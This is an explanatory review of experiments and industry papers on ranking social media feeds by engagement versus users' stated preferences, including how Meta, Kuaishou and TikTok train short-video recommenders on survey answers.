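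Anger is a likely reason political posts are an exception. People often reply to a political tweet because they object to it, and a system that treats replies as a positive signal will show them more tweets they object to. The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Facebook's staff had also concluded that people who engage with a post don't necessarily want more like it.

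### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. They broke ties in the ratings at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-ranked feed, and it had similar effects on readers' own emotions. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about as common, which suggests that readers objected to political hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side.

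On Facebook, by contrast, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly deliberate rather than impulsive. A platform may be able to rank by stated preference without showing people as much of their own side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show readers more of their own side.

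The third feed scores higher on stated preference because it was built to. So this exercise shows how the content would change, but not whether people would be more satisfied after a month of using such a feed, or how much they would engage with it. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, whereas Twitter could search a far larger pool for civil tweets by political opponents.

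The chronological feed was an imperfect baseline too, because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and authors learn to write what it rewards. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Judging tweets one at a time also takes more thought than scrolling past them.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues compared tweets, but they didn't change what people saw from day to day. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

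- an engagement-based feed, designed to resemble those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

The team surveyed participants every week. The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election.

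Despite these differences, the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. But after the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Northwestern University doesn't say how large this difference was and reports it only for the period after the election.

Brady argues that the trade-off between a less divisive feed and a good user experience may be overstated. The result for enjoyment supports this, but it doesn't show that a commercial platform could make the same change without losing engagement. The engagement-based feeds of Twitter and X had increased engagement, whereas Brady's imitation didn't increase posting, liking or sharing, so replacing it would lose little engagement.

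It is also unclear why people preferred the diversified feed. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no decisions about content and only evened out users' influence, but Northwestern University says the feed was also designed to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. If so, people may have enjoyed it more because it filtered content rather than because it reduced the influence of extreme users.

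### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. In 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension spent six weeks hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid anything that a model predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was about 7% of what the platforms tried to show.

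An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 6.8%. The change on Twitter wasn't statistically significant. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day across 38 other websites, including Reddit. Much of the lost time apparently went to these competitors.

To find out whether people were better or worse off, the researchers ran a separate experiment that varied the toxicity of the posts shown to 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase. Entertainment alone doesn't explain the increase, because participants rated a profane post as more entertaining than a similar neutral one but a hateful post as less entertaining.

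The researchers also asked how much people would have to be paid to read similar posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more money for posts like the hateful one, but no significant difference for the profane one. A toxicity filter that treats swearing and hatred alike may therefore remove some posts that people like. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, they kept the finding that toxic posts attract clicks but dropped an earlier statement that engagement and welfare don't necessarily align.

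People may not be better off without toxic posts. In a follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) again hid toxic posts for six weeks, this time on Facebook, X and Reddit. Among the 664 people in the analysis, symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect.

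Loneliness also increased, which the researchers think is the main reason. A rude post by a friend still shows what the friend is arguing about. The results suggest that people can be worse off without a post they dislike, but the surveys measured mental health, not satisfaction with a feed, and the analysis includes only about half of the people who enrolled.

### Five alternative rankings for six months

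The largest of these experiments measured both time spent and reported experience. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They assigned each person to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives designed to benefit society, mostly by reducing political hostility:

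- move up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- do the same, but also move down insults, attacks and moral outrage
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replace political posts with ones that both sides would probably find valuable
- add news from credible and ideologically varied sources.

Averaged over the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers also asked people four questions about their experiences on social media in the past two weeks, and the combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations.

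The drop in reported experience matches the change in time spent on Facebook and Reddit but not on X. But the average score doesn't show whether the people who spent more time on X had worse experiences.

Most of the drop came from the ranking that added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). Both inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The researchers suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued, and that bad news and challenges to people's preconceptions can be unpleasant. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down had no significant effect on reported experience.

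Adding news also significantly reduced people's hostility toward the other party, so a ranking can achieve a social goal while making users' experience slightly worse.

### Feeds that young adults put together

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news, but in a survey with mock social media posts, they often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. In interviews, they then built a news feed for an imaginary person and compared it with one designed to maximize engagement.

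Participants judged the feeds they made to be more satisfying and of higher quality. But people tend to like what they have made, and nobody used the feeds afterward, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to engagement or enjoyment. It also can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and behavior is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. The study's main contribution is showing how participants reasoned. They prioritized accuracy and diversity, but also included posts that the imaginary person would find entertaining or relevant.

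The researchers asked participants to design a feed for someone else because people may give flattering answers about themselves. This reduces that bias but may add another, because participants could choose more serious news for a stranger than they would read themselves.

### Are survey answers more honest than clicks?

The main objection to ranking by stated preference is that people give answers that flatter themselves. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recount how one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix rented DVDs by mail, and returned it unwatched four months later. A recommender that relied on what this customer said they wanted might have kept suggesting admirable films that would also go unwatched.

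But people in these studies didn't always give the answers that would make them look good. Milli's participants could have tried to seem open-minded by asking for more tweets from their political opponents, but the feed based on their answers contained fewer. Adding credible news to people's feeds made their reported experience worse, when it should have improved if they automatically praised worthy content.

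Randomized experiments also reduce the problem. If people exaggerate their satisfaction equally with every feed, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare the groups. It distorts the result only if people exaggerate more about one feed than another, which is more likely when researchers ask about a specific post than when they ask how much people enjoy the service.

Click data has problems at least as serious. The toxic posts led more people to open the comments, yet people found one of them, a hateful post, less entertaining than a neutral post. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, two apps can have identical engagement data even though one is worth 16 times as much to its users. Clicks do show what attracts people in the moment, and a recommender also needs that information.

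Anwar and colleagues therefore propose using both choices and ratings. In their model, every item has some enrichment (the value a person wants from it) and some temptation (its immediate appeal). Both properties affect choices and ratings, but the researchers assume that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, because people think more when they rate something.

Suppose choices depend 30% on enrichment and 70% on temptation, while ratings depend 80% on enrichment and 20% on temptation. If a video scores 6.2 for how readily someone chooses it and 3.2 for how they rate it, then:

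0.3 × enrichment + 0.7 × temptation = 6.2

0.8 × enrichment + 0.2 × temptation = 3.2

The solution is an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. Even the rating of 3.2 overstates the video's value, because temptation raised it. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If ratings depended only 60% on enrichment, the same two scores would imply an enrichment of −0.8, and the person would be better off not watching.

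Their recommender also considers what the person would do otherwise. A moderately enriching video may be a good suggestion for someone who would otherwise scroll aimlessly, but a bad one for a student who would otherwise study for an exam. In simulations and on a large set of film ratings, this approach led to more enriching choices than recommendations based on choices alone or enrichment alone. Those tests didn't involve live users, who might have chosen enriching films and then not watched them.

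## 2024 to 2026: short-video apps train their rankings on survey answers

Several short-video apps now combine behavior and survey answers in their live rankings, as Anwar and colleagues proposed, though by simpler methods. These apps have a particular reason to survey users because each video starts without being chosen, and how soon people swipe it away is often the only reaction the app can record. YouTube had used predicted survey answers since about 2017 without explaining exactly how they enter the ranking, but Meta and Kuaishou have published most of the steps in their methods.

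### Matching interests on Facebook Reels

Reels is Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewer a single question: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. Its research found that a good match depends on the audio, production style and mood as well as the topic.

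Meta first weights the answers to correct for who received the survey and who responded. It then reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict a yes for any user and video. This model's inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of behavior and some new information about the user and the video. Meta uses the resulting estimate in the final ranking score, giving videos with a high chance of a yes a modest boost and moving those with a low chance down. It also uses the estimates at an earlier stage to find candidate videos that fit a user's interests.

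Before the survey, Meta guessed people's interests with a set of rules. When those rules labeled a video as a match, people agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the survey model (a measure called precision). Meta also reports that the rules found 45.4% of the matching videos and the survey model found 66.1%, and that 59.5% of the rules' labels were right, compared with 71.5% of the model's. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches, so for every 1,000 surveyed videos the results would be roughly as follows.

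| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Other videos wrongly labeled as matches | 191 | 151 |

The earlier rules performed poorly. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, and labeling every video "not a match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not.

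In A/B tests on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reports that retention also improved, but gives no figure. The engagement gain is very large for a mature product; YouTube's engineers once looked for gains of 0.2%. But Meta's announcement doesn't define total engagement or give the length of the tests, so the figure is hard to interpret. A 5.2% rise in likes and shares would be much less surprising than a 5.2% rise in time spent.

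A video can also match a viewer's interests without satisfying the viewer. For example, a football fan can say that a dull football video matches their interests perfectly.

The survey model probably adjusts a ranking determined mainly by other predictions. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, lists ten of the significant predictions behind the feed, including how long someone will watch, whether they will like the reel, and whether they will hide it or ask to see less like it. None of the ten predicts a survey answer, though the list isn't complete.

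### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta has also tested a survey question that asks people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this." *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, ICWSM 2026) compared this question with the interest question from Reels and "Was this video worth your time?" on a large social media platform.

The surveys ran in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared after randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones, and showed a thumbnail of the video above the question. Including skipped videos is much better than asking only about watched ones, because people also have opinions about videos they skip after one second.

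Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse, much as Christakopoulou and colleagues had at Google. The weighting made respondents resemble the larger group in age, region, activity and time on the platform, with differences below 0.1 standard deviations on every characteristic. The weights can't correct for any tendency of satisfied people to answer more often than dissatisfied people with the same characteristics.

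Next, Bakhshi and colleagues tried to predict whether each person would come back the following day. Their basic model used the person's past 28 days of activity, their activity that day, details of the video and their reaction to it. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

| Survey answer added | Number of answers | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
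|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. This fits what platforms had said at Cunningham's workshop, that some survey models correlated with retention and others didn't, depending on the wording. "Worth your time" could still be a good measure of satisfaction, because someone can be glad they spent a minute on a video and have no particular reason to open the app the next day.

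Five percentage points is a large gain from one answer about one video, and it may be partly because the answer reflects the person as much as the video. Suppose one user says "very likely" after every video and another always says "unlikely". Their answers would predict very well which of them returns, but would be useless for deciding what to show either of them. Ranking videos for someone requires knowing how that person's answers differ between videos, which the prediction test doesn't measure.

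### From a predicted answer to a boost or a demotion

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance, p, that someone would say they were likely or very likely to return. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model less accurate. The estimate then changes a video's ranking score in one of three ways:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus, α.
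- If p is below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p).
- If p is anywhere in between, its score stays the same.

The platform can tune α and β. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, the adjustments would be:

| Predicted chance (p) | Change in ranking score |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.77 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | −0.14 |

The researchers set the upper cut-off so that 80% of the predictions behind boosts would be right, but accepted 60% for demotions, so about two in five demoted videos would have received a positive answer. The proportional penalty limits the effect of these errors, since a video just below 0.38 loses almost nothing. The wide neutral zone also makes sense for a model that is often wrong, because it leaves uncertain cases to the existing ranking.

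A 14-day A/B test had these results. The paper describes the changes both as percent and as percentage points, and percent seems more likely.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

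Bakhshi and colleagues measure retention by sessions per user. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a gain of 0.03% is about one extra visit a year, and the margin of error is almost as large as the gain. The drop in complaints is much clearer. Some of that drop may be automatic, though, because the survey model uses signs of negative feedback as inputs, so it can demote videos that people tend to complain about, regardless of their survey answers.

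None of the reported outcomes is a survey answer, so the test doesn't show whether people became more satisfied, or even whether more of them said they would return. Meta used a survey to find a better proxy for retention. That is a reasonable goal for a company, but it reverses the usual idea of checking behavior against what people say.

### Kuaishou's separate path for survey answers

Kuaishou asks viewers about their satisfaction directly through EASQ, a system described in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A small box at the bottom of a playing video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can tap "satisfied," "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. The box appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

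Kuaishou shows the survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a hypothetical app with 10 billion views a day would collect up to a million answers daily, but it would also have thousands of records of clicks, likes and watch time for each answer. If a model learns from all of these together, the survey answers hardly affect it.

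In *SAQRec*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had tried to solve this at Kuaishou by training one model on the few survey answers available and using it to estimate satisfaction for every view. They then trained the recommender on these estimates as well as on clicks. Li and colleagues objected that the first model was trained in advance, so the recommender couldn't keep adapting as new answers came in.

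EASQ instead gives the survey answers their own path through the main model. The model's lower layers turn information about the user and the video into an internal description, which the upper layers turn into a score. Li and colleagues added a small adapter beside the lower layers and a second set of upper layers that predicts survey answers. Survey answers train both additions without changing the main model's lower layers. Behavioral data trains the main model without changing the adapter, but the main model still receives the adapter's output, so it can use what the adapter learned from the survey answers.

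A second mechanism acts on the main model's scores directly. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. Suppose the surveys favor video A over video B, but the main model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.6 because B gets more engagement. The survey path scores them at 0.6 and 0.3. The ratio of A's score to B's is therefore 0.5 in the main model and 2 in the survey path. Training tries to reduce this quantity, called a loss:

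loss = −log σ(0.1 × log(main model's ratio / survey path's ratio))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss in the example is 0.765. It would fall to 0.693 if the main model agreed with the survey path, so training pushes A up relative to B. The push is stronger when the main model lags behind the survey path, but with a multiplier of only 0.1, the difference is about 7% in this case. The loss therefore acts mostly as a steady pressure to rank videos with satisfied answers above those with dissatisfied ones.

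Kuaishou ranks videos using only the main model's score, and survey answers affect that score because they have already changed the model during training. Meta instead uses a predicted survey answer to adjust the final score.

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
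| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Engagement and reported satisfaction rose together in both settings. But as with YouTube's multi-expert model, these results don't show how raising watch time alone would have affected satisfaction.

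Detecting changes this small takes many answers. If 70% of answers are normally "satisfied," detecting the gain in the first setting requires about 78,000 answers per group by the standard formula, and detecting the gain in the second requires about 240,000. With 10 billion views a day, a group with 5.1% of the traffic would collect up to about 360,000 answers in a week. A very large app can therefore measure these gains even at Kuaishou's response rate, but doing so would be difficult for an app a tenth of the size.

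### The people who answer

Response rates of around 2% are normal for these surveys, since Google's was about the same. But the people who respond may not be typical users. Zhang and colleagues used a week of data from 9,756 people who had responded to surveys. These people gave about 62,000 answers on 6.5 million interactions, or nearly one answer per 100, which is roughly 100 times the overall rate that Li and colleagues report. The app may have shown surveys more often in 2023, and the sample excluded people who never respond, but a small group of keen respondents seems to supply much of the data.

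To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues weighted the answers too, based on both the user and the video. Without this correction, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.533 to 0.520. That measure was based on which video someone next watched for long enough to count as a click, so it doesn't show that the correction improved the satisfaction estimates themselves. In a seven-day live test, their recommender increased watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback. EASQ's formula for learning from survey answers, by contrast, gives every pair of videos the same weight.

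TikTok corrects for nonresponse in the same way. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe two surveys in its feed. One asks whether people liked a video, and the other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A model predicts the answers, and TikTok adds each prediction, weighted, to the ranking score. For the satisfaction survey, correcting for nonresponse raised the model's chance of picking out the disliked video in a pair from 71% to 86% among the quarter of users least likely to submit an answer.

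After TikTok launched the system, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. These figures show fewer bad experiences, but not whether people liked the remaining videos more. Yu and colleagues say the share of "like" answers correlates strongly with the number of people using TikTok each day, but they give no figure and don't say whether the correlation holds across experiments or only over time. If both just rose over the same months, the correlation would be very weak evidence that they are related.

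Yu and colleagues also warn that some people answer at random. This is a serious problem mainly for rare answers. Suppose 10% of respondents tap "yes" or "no" at random. If 70% of the others are satisfied, the survey shows 68%, which is close enough. If only 2% of the others find a video inappropriate, the survey shows 6.8%, and nearly three-quarters of those complaints are random taps.

### When engagement signals disagree with each other

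EASQ's main model still learns mostly from predicted behaviors, which often conflict. One video may rank higher for watch time and another for likes and comments. A July 2026 follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examined how these conflicts affect the training data. For each pair of videos, it compared the average order given by the behaviors with the order given by survey answers, and called the gap "satisfaction label bias."

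They redesigned the model to produce an uncertainty estimate with each score, and trained that estimate to be higher for videos whose position varied a lot between behaviors. Across 3 million samples, the estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with the label bias. Behavior was a worse guide to survey answers when the signals from different behaviors conflicted.

Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose users prefer video A to video B in surveys. If four of eight behaviors indicate a preference for A and four for B, their average is halfway between the videos, which gives an error of 0.5 whichever video users prefer. If all eight indicate the same video, the error is 0 when that video is A and 1 when it is B. Unanimous behaviors will therefore have a smaller average error than evenly split ones as long as they are right more than half the time.

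A correlation of 0.65 suggests that they do much better than that. In a simplified case where half of the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split, the unanimous behaviors would have to match the survey almost 90% of the time to produce this correlation. The real data are messier, and they cover only videos that people answered surveys about. Still, the result suggests that engagement is a more reliable sign of satisfaction when people finish, like, share and comment on a video than when they only finish it.

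Shao and colleagues then gave the conflicting pairs more weight in training. They argue that the easy pairs otherwise dominate and the model never learns to handle the hard ones, though the extra weight doesn't make a doubtful label more accurate. On past data, the model put a video with a satisfied answer first 53.1% of the time, compared with 48.5% for EASQ. In a seven-day live test, it raised watch time by 0.22% over EASQ, but the published results of that test are all behavioral, so they don't confirm that live users were more satisfied.

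A second follow-up, *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), deals with errors in the behavior predictions themselves. It estimates how likely such errors are to have reversed the order of two videos and corrects the training accordingly. Adding DrEM to a ranking model trained without surveys increased comments by 1.39% and follows by 1.20%. Adding it to EASQ increased them by only 0.18% and 0.46%. Huang and colleagues think the survey answers had already removed some of the noise, leaving less to fix. That is plausible for comments and follows, but time spent in the app and seven-day retention both rose slightly more when DrEM was added to EASQ. Huang and colleagues didn't report survey answers for this test either.

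### Why Meta and Kuaishou seem to disagree

Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to the question about returning shared little information with any engagement signal, which they give as a reason to run the survey. Li and colleagues found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with ones they called dissatisfying, which they cite as evidence that their survey is valid. The two companies' results seem to conflict.

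Meta's and Kuaishou's results conflict mostly because the companies used different measures. Meta used mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Kuaishou compared averages, which can differ greatly even when mutual information is very low. In an invented example, 70% of viewers are satisfied with a video, and 6% of satisfied viewers like it, compared with 2% of dissatisfied viewers. Satisfaction triples the chance of a like, but the mutual information is only 0.006 bits. Knowing whether someone tapped "like" removes less than 1% of the uncertainty about their survey answer, because most satisfied viewers don't tap it.

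The values at Meta were all below 0.15, but such low values don't necessarily mean the relationships were weak. An action that happens on only 2% of views can't share more than 0.14 bits with any other measure, so unless Meta rescaled the figures, rare actions such as shares would fall below 0.15 however strong the relationship. For two normally distributed measures, 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the unit. That is well above the typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers that one platform reported at Cunningham's workshop.

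Kuaishou also compared each person with their own average, which removes the difference between people who like everything and people who never like anything. In pooled data, such differences can hide a link between a person's satisfaction and their behavior. The survey questions also differed, and a person can be satisfied with a video without intending to come back for more.

The two companies also surveyed people at different moments, but this doesn't readily explain their disagreement. Meta also asked about skipped videos, which people usually rate low, so its surveys should have shown a stronger link between ratings and engagement, not a weaker one.

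Kuaishou showed people the survey only after they had watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point. Li and colleagues compared engagement with the surveyed videos to each person's average across all videos, presumably including the ones they swiped away at once. Almost any video that reached the survey would look good against that average, so the higher engagement with satisfying videos is partly guaranteed by the survey's timing. The result for dissatisfying videos is much more convincing, because people engaged with them less than with their average video despite having watched enough to see the survey.

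Meta's own systems show that engagement contains information about survey answers. Both of its survey models use predicted behavior, such as the chance of a like, as a main input. Without that information, the Reels model couldn't have raised precision from 48% to 63%. Each signal is weak evidence of what someone thinks of a video, but a model that combines many of them can predict survey answers moderately well. Much of the information in those answers is still available only from the survey.

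### The same survey as target and judge

Meta trained the Reels model to predict answers to the interest survey, ranked videos by its predictions, and reported that interest ratings had improved. Kuaishou did the same with satisfaction. A gain on this kind of test shows that the model works on live users, but not that the survey measures the right thing. If people tapped "satisfied" on every puppy video, whether or not they liked it, the model would learn to show puppy videos and the satisfaction rate would go up.

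Goodhart's law applies to surveys as well as to watch time. The danger is probably smaller with surveys, because creators can't easily see which videos earn good answers, which makes the answers harder to game. Creators could still learn to make videos that leave a pleasant impression at seven seconds, when the question may appear, but get worse afterward.

The trigger can also change the results without any change in what people think of the videos. Suppose 600 of 1,000 videos hold someone's attention long enough for the survey to appear, and people would call 420 of those satisfying, a rate of 70%. If the new ranking leads people to swipe away six of the unsatisfying videos a little sooner, the survey never appears on those six, and the rate becomes 420 out of 594, or 70.7%. That is a relative gain of 1%, slightly more than EASQ achieved in either setting, even though the videos are no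 better. Kuaishou's figures are consistent with this, because views rose by more than watch time in both settings, so people spent slightly less time on each video. Meta avoids the problem by also asking about skipped videos.

A better test would use a survey question that the company hadn't used in training. Facebook came close with its model of dislikes, which improved answers to "worth your time" without being trained on them. Meta already asks at least three different questions about videos, so it could train on one and test with another with little extra effort. A question about the whole session would be better still, because people can rate every video in a feed well and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a question about a single video misses this, and suggest surveying people about sessions in future work.

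The tests were also too short to reveal slow reversals like the ones at YouTube and Facebook. TikTok did run what it calls long-term experiments on one improvement to its survey model, and found that retention rose by 0.01%. For the Kuaishou systems and Retentive Relevance, the published evidence covers only one or two weeks. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

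Company employees wrote all of these accounts, some with university researchers, and a company has little reason to publish a survey model that failed. The consistent results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Still, selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because when survey answers improved at Meta and Kuaishou, engagement also rose. A company that expected surveys to reduce watch time would have had an obvious reason not to try them, but no such reduction appeared, at least over a week or two.
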